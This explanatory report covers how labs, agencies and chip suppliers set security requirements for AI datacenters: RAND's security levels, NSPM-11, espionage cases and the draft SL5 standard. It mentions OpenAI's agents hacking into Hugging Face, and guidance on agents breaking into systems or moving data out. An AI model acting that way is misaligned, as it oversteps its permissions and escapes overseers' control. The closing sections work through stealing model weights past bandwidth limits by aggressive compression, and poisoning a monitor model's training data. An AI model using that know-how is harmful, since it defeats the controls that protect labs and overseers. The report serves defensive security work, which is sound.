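# How AI labs, intelligence agencies and chip suppliers set security requirements for AI datacenters

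## What is being protected, from whom, and by whom

Security requirements for AI datacenters govern who may enter the buildings where companies train and run AI models, which software may run on the machines inside, and how the hardware must behave under attack. They matter most for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab cannot meet these requirements alone. Another company, the datacenter operator, often runs the building and its machines. Chip suppliers design the accelerators, the chips that do the AI computation. Intelligence agencies employ the people who know most about how foreign intelligence services break into such places. In the United States, these parties deal with each other through several partial channels, and no single body brings them all together to set the requirements.

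### A model's way through the datacenter

To train a model, thousands of accelerators process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learns. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Engineers save copies of the weights during training and put the finished set into storage. They normally encrypt it, which makes the encryption keys about as valuable as the file. To serve users, the lab loads copies of the weights onto accelerators, often in several places at once, and the chips use them to compute answers. Users send requests and receive answers through an interface, without direct access to the weights.

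The weights are exposed to people and machines at each of these points, and also when researchers modify a trained model, lab staff use it internally, or customers run it on their own premises.

Weights get most of the attention because stealing them is so much cheaper than making them. A thief avoids paying for training, data collection and years of research. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and would need to know its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that malicious actors could remove the lab's safeguards from a stolen model, and that such actors face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the lab. Governments also care because an adversary with stolen weights could wipe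 out years of technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

Defenders have one advantage, which is that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If hardware limited the outgoing connection to one megabyte a second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy out, and somebody might notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted called such a limit incredibly useful, while others thought it both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

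Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because they can't be kept in one secure place and their copies can't be counted. A better way to train a model can fit into a few lines of code or an engineer's head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the study of weights, describes this know-how as spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people, so a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

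An attacker may also prefer to sabotage a model, by corrupting its training data or weights, rather than steal it. In *Security*, a talk on datacenters and model weights, Thiergart (2025) raised this possibility in response to the objection that there is little point in guarding American models so closely if China is catching up anyway. She argued that closely matched rivals have more reason to sabotage each other, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors and a delay of weeks might decide who leads. That last step is speculative, and she admitted that nobody knows how long a delay would be fatal. Even without it, a rival would have reason to wreck a training run that costs a hundred million dollars, and the best sabotage would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary disappointing result.

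### Five levels of attacker

How much security is enough depends on who might attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and collected 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from password guessing to bribery to military takeover. With the experts' help, it estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It used these estimates to build a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a kind of attacker. Roughly, RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the attack that the measure stops.

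| Level | Attacker the system can probably withstand | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
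| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production use sit on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL4 and SL5 differ as much in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target as in the attacker's skill. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but it reserves its full resources for a handful of targets. SL5 is meant for a lab that has become one of those targets.

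The lower rows of this table are much better supported than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top state that was determined to get in. RAND presented its lists as a starting point rather than a complete standard. It also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

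No public audit has rated the labs on this scale. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, and it is now well over a year old.

### From levels to controls

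A security level is a goal, so it has to be translated into controls, which are specific requirements that an inspector can check. For example, a control might require guards to keep the datacenter locked at all times, or staff to regularly sweep the premises for unauthorised devices. Most of the practical work of setting security requirements is choosing controls and wording them so that two inspectors would reach the same verdict.

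Almost everyone who writes security requirements starts from an existing set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53, which is general enough to cover both a payroll system and a hall full of accelerators. An overlay is a list of additions and changes that adapts an existing catalogue to a particular use. An overlay for AI datacenters might keep the ordinary rule about visitor logs, tighten the one about portable devices, and add a limit on how fast data may leave the machines that hold model weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay. Neither a catalogue nor an overlay is binding on a private company by itself.

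RAND also borrowed from existing government requirements. Its SL3 list includes the measures in SP 800-171, a smaller NIST publication for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest of the government's regular security baselines for unclassified cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information. RAND acknowledged that a detailed list can distract a company from its own weak spots, while a loose one lets a company follow every instruction and remain insecure. Attackers need only one way in, so excellent encryption of one copy of the weights doesn't help if the company has forgotten about a second, unencrypted copy.

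### What has actually happened

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer at one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

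The stolen files described Google's datacenter technology: its own accelerators, its systems built on graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a single training machine. The Justice Department's description of the stolen secrets does not include model weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September he was sentenced to twelve months less one day (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling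 the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In October, while his appeal was under way, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The court record so far supports a theft by an insider with business plans in China, but it does not support a finding that he knowingly served a foreign state. Such an insider is an SL3 attacker on RAND's scale. The theft did not take great technical skill. Ding uploaded files for most of a year, and prosecutors said an intern used his badge to make him seem to be at the office while he was promoting his company in China.

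The second case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI alleges that an engineer who had worked there since July 2025 hid it about two days earlier, and that he had used an AI assistant to ask about meeting-room calendars (The Straits Times, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. The FBI does not explain in its complaint what he wanted the recordings for (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

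That statement is somewhat reassuring about the weights but less so about everything else. A recorder behind a television could not capture terabytes of weights, but it could record a researcher explaining why the last training run worked.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND does count one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and one of Mistral's in 2024. The absence of a confirmed theft offers little reassurance, because a state could have stolen weights without the theft becoming public. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers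 them, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The labs' own incidents in 2026 made the models themselves part of the threat. Mint, for example, recounts the July disclosure that OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Who knows what

Labs know what is worth stealing because they know how capable a model is and which of their methods a rival lacks. They also know which employees need access to the weights, though RAND's experts disagreed about how many should have it. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. When a lab rents its computing, the datacenter operator hires the guards and decides who repairs a broken machine at night, and the operator may know little about the model it is hosting. Some companies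 hold several of these positions. Google develops models, runs datacenters and designs chips, which is why one engineer's files could cover a wide range of its work.

Chip suppliers control the protections built into the hardware, which neither labs nor operators can add afterwards. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It wants the hardware itself to provide the protection, and an audit of the code that runs on it. Only the supplier can change the hardware's design, and usually no one else has the full plans.

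Intelligence agencies hold the knowledge about the attackers. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, so a lab preparing for a state attack must partly guess what to expect. The agencies now work under NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security enterprise. They also have long experience in keeping secrets, but their methods transfer badly to AI labs. Thiergart argues that security clearances take too long for the industry, that labs depend on many technical staff who are not US citizens, and that splitting information into sealed compartments would slow research too much. She wants government methods adapted where possible and new ones developed where not.

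Confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured as a next step, depends on several organisations. It is a hardware protection that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, even from the machine's operator. The supplier has to build it into the chip, and the operator has to install those chips and switch the protection on. The lab has to make its software run inside it and check the chip's attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software it is running. If a foreign service has already found a way around the protection, the people most likely to know work in an intelligence agency, and they may not be free to tell the supplier, operator or lab.

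## How intelligence agencies help companies secure AI datacenters

Intelligence agencies can privately brief company executives about attackers when they cannot publish what they know. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own sensitive systems, has done this for years. In *When Silicon Valley Met the NSA*, The Information reports that top executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Intel regularly visited a secure room at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. There, the NSA and other agencies gave them top-secret intelligence about threats to their systems from foreign governments, including China, Russia and Iran. The report relies on anonymous accounts from six people who attended and from others who heard about the meetings from participants.

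At these meetings, agencies and companies told each other how hackers had attacked and compromised them, and the executives answered questions about how they would help the government in a major cyber war. Intel attended, so at least one chip supplier heard the warnings directly.

A secret briefing is a poor way to set security requirements, though, because the engineers who have to act on it probably have no clearance. An executive who learns that a foreign intelligence service can break into a certain kind of server can't pass this on to the engineer who maintains those servers. Somebody first has to turn the secret into an instruction that anyone may read, such as "replace this component", without revealing how the agency found out.

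Agencies also issue public warnings. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government body, has published security advice for technology startups and bulletins that each describe one foreign intelligence threat and some ways to counter it. In 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned technology companies at Stanford University that authoritarian states were after their innovations, as Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* recounts. Companies can share such warnings freely, but datacenter engineers learn little from general ones, such as a warning that China is interested in AI.

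### The NSA's center for AI security

The NSA AI Security Center is supposed to turn this knowledge into practical help for AI companies. By October 2026 the agency was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's website lists it under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also offers free security resources to defence contractors. The NSA is therefore extending to AI companies a kind of relationship it developed for firms that build weapons.

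The center's public work includes advice it writes with civilian agencies. On 20 October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced guidance from the center, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. It contains ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take real-world actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into other systems or moving sensitive data out. The NSA strongly encourages organisations to adopt the practices but does not require them to. The guidance is also about models that misbehave during testing. That is a different problem from a foreign service trying to steal models, but a datacenter that can stop its own agents from moving data out has made some progress on both.

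The NSA has more authority over the government's own machines. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems, roughly the computers that the military and intelligence agencies depend on, and describes the NSA director's role as their National Manager. A lab's commercial datacenter generally falls outside this category, even if it holds a dangerous model, so the NSA has to rely on persuasion there.

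### What section 4(c) orders

Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes protecting AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation as the memo's other aim. The main provision on protecting private companies' AI is a single paragraph, section 4(c).

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president orders the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies". The NSA must work through its AI Security Center, and the officials must consult the president's science adviser. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026.

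The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies, "including from malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The attacker uses the same interface as any customer, so physical security at the datacenter doesn't prevent the attack. By including distillation, the White House extended the partnerships beyond protecting buildings and preventing the theft of files.

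NSPM-11 requires the officials to develop partnerships with willing companies, but the six forms of help it lists are optional (the partnerships "may include" them). Two modest agreements to exchange threat reports would arguably satisfy the order. It provides no money of its own, so carrying it out depends on what Congress appropriates, and it gives companies no right to demand help in court.

Oddly, the memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which contains NIST and therefore CAISI, the government's main technical contact for the labs. It is addressed to the FBI's director, but section 4(c) gives the FBI no task. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so a lab could still get different advice from several of them.

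Section 4(c) concerns the security of the building where a model is kept, whereas the executive order of 2 June 2026, issued three days earlier, concerns the testing of models before release. Those tests assess what a model can do in the hands of its users, so a model could pass all of them and still be kept in a building that a competent foreign intelligence service could enter.

### The six forms of help

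Sharing **threat intelligence** continues the Fort Meade briefings. An agency can tell a company which foreign groups are interested in it and how they operate. The company can describe break-ins on its own network, which the agency may otherwise never see. Classification limits what the agency can share. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, later wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The proposal asks the intelligence agencies for regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and for faster clearances so that key people in industry can read them. NSPM-11 does not mention clearances.

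Companies may also have legal reasons not to share threat information with federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some liability when they do, and without that protection their lawyers would have good reason to advise against sharing. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged Congress to renew the act.

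**Joint red-teaming** means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. Commercial firms sell this service, but Nevo argues that they cannot copy the techniques of an advanced state. He wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would break in, deceive staff, and use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. They would also start from an insider's login to test what a rogue employee could do.

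This requires the company to open its systems to government hackers and accept some risk of disruption. The agency takes a risk too, because any zero-day it uses in an exercise might become known and lose its value. An agency that also spies abroad therefore has reason to hold back its best ones. The memorandum's phrase, "joint AI red-team exercises", could also describe attempts to make a model misbehave, so a lab might take part in many such exercises without anyone testing the datacenter's security.

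Intelligence agencies may be able to help most with **personnel vetting**, because they can check names against records that employers can't see. A company would give them the names of people with access to weights or other secrets, and might then receive a warning without the reasons for it. Employment law limits what the company can do with such a warning. Nevo suggests that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles security for contractors with clearances, design a screening process that doesn't cripple hiring. He thinks this may require exceptions in employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

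The fourth form of help is **joint research that companies cannot do alone**. Nevo's examples are mostly about hardware. The government has anti-tamper technology, which protects a device against someone who opens it, and technology that limits the signals equipment gives off, because a nearby spy may be able to reconstruct data from them. It has refused to share some of its anti-tamper work in the past. Nevo wants agencies to license or release what they can, pay to adapt it for ordinary hardware designs, and run laboratories where testers try to break into AI hardware. Chip suppliers would have to contribute engineers and detailed knowledge of their designs. Even then, the results would take years to reach a working datacenter.

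**Datacenter security** is the broadest item and the only one that mentions datacenters. NSPM-11 refers to improving the physical and cyber security of the nation's datacenters but leaves the details open. An agency could inspect a site, advise on guards and network design, or describe how foreign services have entered similar sites. It would need the cooperation of whoever runs the building, so if a lab rents its computing, an agreement with the lab alone would not give the agency access.

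The last form is **technical support similar to that given to the Defense Industrial Base**, the companies that supply the military. The NSA already has a team and services for these companies, so this is probably the easiest promise to keep. But the government also imposes duties on defence contractors, such as the rules in SP 800-171, while section 4(c) could give a lab similar support without similar duties.

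Two other paragraphs of NSPM-11, both about the government's own use of AI, come closer to actual requirements. Within the same 120 days, officials had to write guidance establishing baseline AI security practices for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They also had to propose standard methods for testing AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems conform to expectations. The White House reviews both before publication. A private lab might encounter these practices in a government contract, but section 4(c) does not oblige it to follow them elsewhere.

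### After the deadline

Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to name the partners, publish the terms or report on progress. Other parts of NSPM-11 do require reports, for example when an agency grants a company a waiver. Outsiders have no reliable way to tell which of the six forms of help, if any, a lab is receiving. The NSA center published guidance on 20 October, 17 days after the deadline, but it is not evidence of a partnership because it advises organisations in general.

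The government has been more open about its arrangements for quantum computing. An FBI-led team with members from the CIA, the NSA and the departments of War and Homeland Security helps quantum researchers guard against spies and hackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *FBI-Led Team Protects Quantum Research From Spies, Hackers*. The team looks for each organisation's weak points and writes a plan tailored to it. Its head, Michael Massetti, said that an executive order of 22 June 2026 confirmed the FBI's leading role and called for the team to expand. Quantum researchers therefore know which agency is in charge, whereas Section 4(c) lists four officials for AI companies and calls for coordination.

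Individual plans may protect each organisation better than a general list would, but they don't create a common requirement that an inspector could apply to every organisation.

Some agencies worked with technology companies before NSPM-11 and outside its terms. Air Force special agents work in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin, inside startup incubators, university laboratories and venture-backed firms, according to *From the Valley to the Battlefield*, an article by Brading from the service's own public affairs office. The agents' job is to stop adversaries from getting technology that the Air Force may later need.

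In November 2026, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complained that the help was often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Both could be right, because an agent may visit a company often, collect its reports of suspicious approaches and give general advice, yet be forbidden to say whether any of those approaches came from a foreign intelligence service.

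Intelligence agencies may fail to warn a company's leaders about a serious threat, as allegations about Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, illustrate. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, cites people briefed on surveillance in the case. They said US officials had concluded that an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter company that bought Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The surveillance revealed, they said, that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They also said that Huang had received no defensive briefing, the warning that officials sometimes give to Americans whom foreign services are targeting. Nvidia said it was confident that the government would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry.

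Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang's Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare* reports that Nvidia's spokesman also said US intelligence had never given Huang such a briefing. The board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Albeu reports that the board cited guidance from high levels of the US government that his return posed no risk to national security.

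The claims about the executive rest on anonymous accounts of classified findings, but nobody seems to dispute that the head of the company was not warned. One reason may be that the surveillance was still going on, and a warning might have changed how he behaved towards the person under surveillance. The reason may also have been political. Swan and colleagues write that President Trump heard about the findings roughly a year earlier and chose not to act, and that he has been wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales. Faster clearances would not solve either problem. An agency sometimes has good reasons of its own not to inform a company, and the company cannot know when this is happening.

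In July, some former officials also told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. The administration has also disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce departments against technology theft and export violations. The force had brought criminal cases in 25 matters by the end of 2024. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports the White House's response that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42 percent in 2025. That rise could reflect better policing or more spying, and arrests usually happen after the secrets have been stolen.

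The companies are also building their own counterintelligence services. According to Key4biz, a woman twice approached a Google AI engineer in New York. He reported it, and Google's security team later told him that she was very probably a spy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officers bring experience and contacts, and they know which questions to ask, but they normally lose access to current intelligence when they leave the job.

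### Nevo's case for a sprint to SL5

Nevo thinks voluntary cooperation on this scale will not get the country to SL5, the top of RAND's scale. He gives two reasons why the market falls short. First, a company bears only part of the harm when its systems are compromised. For instance, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not will fall behind. As evidence, he cites the labs' published policies at the time. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

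He proposes a national programme of two to three years, led by the National Security Council and the White House science office. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as red teams. Several parts resemble the items in section 4(c), but he asks for much more.

| What Nevo proposes | Who would supply it | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly attacks on important AI systems, with rapid repair of serious flaws | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Joint red-team exercises, if both sides want them |
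| Regular and emergency threat reports, faster clearances | Intelligence agencies | Sharing of threat intelligence |
| Screening of staff with sensitive access | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Help with vetting |
| Hardware that resists tampering and leaks fewer signals | Research agencies, with AI and hardware companies | Joint research |
| A full-scale SL5 datacenter | War or Energy Department | A plan for secure computing for the government's own use |

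A private company cannot legally break into places as a foreign intelligence service does, grant security clearances, or access secret anti-tamper designs. Cost is also part of the case for a government datacenter. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a highly secure AI datacenter without government support.

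He would first have CAISI and the War and Energy departments study whether an existing site could be converted. The government would then build small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train large new ones. These would test the security technology, handle sensitive work for government clients, and house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be critical only after training. Finally, the government would own the full-scale sites and public-private partnerships would run them. Only vetted people needed at the site would have physical access.

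Nevo wants the country to have SL5 tools ready in case a model becomes strategically important, but he does not ask for SL5 everywhere at once. He argues that developing the tools does not by itself slow AI down. This limited request makes his proposal easier to accept but also weaker. If competition keeps labs from paying for security today, it will presumably also keep them from adopting expensive tools later. Nevo says that the government could later require adoption, pay for it or leave it to the companies, but his own account of the market suggests that leaving it to the companies would fail.

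An option is also of little use if it takes too long to carry out. A company can't quickly move its whole operation into a sealed building once an attack is under way. The pilot facilities are the proposal's best answer to this, since the company could at least move a finished model into one.

### Lab models at national laboratories

The government-owned sites that Nevo describes would resemble the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which already work with frontier labs. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS. OpenAI still owns the models, but Los Alamos controls the building and the computer that runs this copy of the weights, so both are responsible for protecting it.

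The partnerships are likely to grow. CSIS notes that Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to work with industry on AI models. The companies get access to decades of scientific data and to physical simulations that few others can run, and the laboratories can use the models in their research.

According to CSIS, an AI datacenter's nuclear surroundings may deter some adversaries from breaking in. The United States might mistake a spy seeking commercial secrets for one scouting nuclear systems, and respond far more harshly. The same mistake could also lead to retaliation between nuclear powers over an intrusion meant only to steal a model.

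Classified nuclear weapons systems run on networks with no outside connection, and CSIS warns that even those are not immune to attack. Much of the laboratories' AI work takes place outside these networks, in less restricted settings such as unclassified research clusters and cloud tools. When a laboratory is hard to enter, an attacker has more reason to go after a partner. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. The administration's planned American Science Cloud would create more such partners by opening laboratory data to agencies, universities and companies. CSIS therefore wants strict approval and identity checks for the cloud's members, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.

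Shared custody also needs specific rules on who holds the encryption keys, who approves each person with access, who decides when to install a new version, and who tells the other party about a break-in. CSIS found that public plans set out only broad ambitions, and it called for clear operating frameworks. The lab and the agency may want different rules. A lab would like to be able to withdraw or disable its model if a copy is at risk, but under NSPM-11, national security agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

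## The draft standard for withstanding the strongest state attackers

In May 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a private group, published the first draft of a voluntary standard for the kind of SL5 datacenter that Nevo proposes. The draft covers the datacenter's walls, networks, chips and staff rules.

### Who wrote it

The task force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. Thiergart led it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. Its technical group includes security engineers from the labs, government specialists and datacenter providers, and security leaders from industry steer the project.

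*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page on the institute's website, also lists unnamed "chip providers" among the group's executive members, alongside lab decision-makers and national security leaders. At least one chip supplier has therefore probably taken part, but outsiders can't tell which one, or whether its engineers think they can build what the draft requires. This matters because some of the most demanding controls concern the inside of the chip.

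Thiergart put the membership at around 40 in May 2025. The group's page gives more than 50, and her profile at MATS, a research training programme, gives more than 100 specialists, some of them from the US intelligence community. These figures all seem to come from the group or its founder. Members may not speak for their employers, so an intelligence officer can give good advice without the agency having approved the result.

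### One isolated network inside another

The task force copies each control in its overlay word for word from NIST's catalogue, then adapts it to AI. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve certain sensitive commands and lets the organisation choose which ones. The task force emphasises commands that touch protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, it also requires one of the two people to hold the highest staff clearance. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's study of gaps in existing rules, also recommends adapting a NIST baseline. NIST has a separate draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* by Guo and Tomlinson (2026).

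The outermost layer of the design is an isolated network on which the lab develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This is meant to stop remote hackers who find a flaw in an internet-facing server and work inwards from there.

The public can't reach any part of this network either, so a lab apparently could not run a public chatbot on it. In 2025 Thiergart still called it an open question whether labs could go on answering users' requests at SL5. Her MATS profile now describes the goal as protecting labs' core internal operations. That would suit a lab that keeps its strongest model for its own research. A lab that also wants to sell access to the model would have to put a copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and thieves would probably target that copy.

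Researchers still need data and code from outside. Under the draft, everything that comes in goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned training data, malicious code and inputs designed to make a model misbehave. People review suspicious items, or at least a sample of them. Researchers have to wait for these checks before they can use a new dataset or code library.

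The screening may also fail. The task force admits that recognising such content reliably is an unsolved research problem, and that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why this could be the weakest part of the design. A lab can restrict outgoing data because the results of experiments are usually small, but it can't restrict incoming data nearly as much because training requires huge amounts of it. An attacker who can't steal the model might therefore sabotage it, for example by planting a hidden weakness in the training data of a second model that monitors the first for dangerous behaviour.

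Inside the isolated network, the weights are kept in smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, answering requests, and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. This protects against malicious software that has got past the outer layers, and against an employee who tries to run a program that copies the weights.

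Researchers normally type a command, look at the result and type another. The task force bans this kind of interactive programming in the enclave, so every change to the code must be tested and signed first. To limit the disruption, it allows untested code elsewhere on the isolated network, on confined machines with few privileges. A protected model in the enclave could design experiments and have them run on those machines. Less sensitive models can also stay outside the enclave. Interpretability researchers gain least from these concessions because the protected models they study can't leave the enclave.

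### How long it would take to steal the weights

Hardware limits the speed of the enclave's outgoing connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a datacenter, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit holds even if the attacker controls every computer in the enclave and no alarm goes off. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

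Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the lab stores each one in 8 bits, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Copying the weights out would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about 93 days at one megabit a second. The task force has not set a limit itself, but tells each lab to choose one that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

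An attacker can shorten the 93 days by compressing the weights. A thief can compress them further than companies usually do, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently straight away and can be repaired after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.6 percent.

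They also found signs that larger models compress better, and suggested that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody knows whether either result would hold for a frontier model, but a careful defender should assume that something like the first result does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats about one bit per parameter as probably feasible, based on earlier work by two members of the same team.

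| What the thief sends | Size in bits | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits each | 1.15 trillion | 2 minutes | 13 days |
| The same model at 0.1 bits each | 100 billion | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| A model of 10 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 80 billion | 8 seconds | 22 hours |

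The other weakness of a speed limit, shown in the last row, is that it protects small models badly. It works only when the weights are far larger than anything the lab needs to send out, and the task force says a lab must use other controls when they aren't. If researchers pack most of a frontier model's ability into a much smaller model, that model will need a much tighter limit.

A slower theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39 percent of the time and a 13-day theft about 87 percent of the time. The speed limit does little without good monitoring, which the draft also requires.

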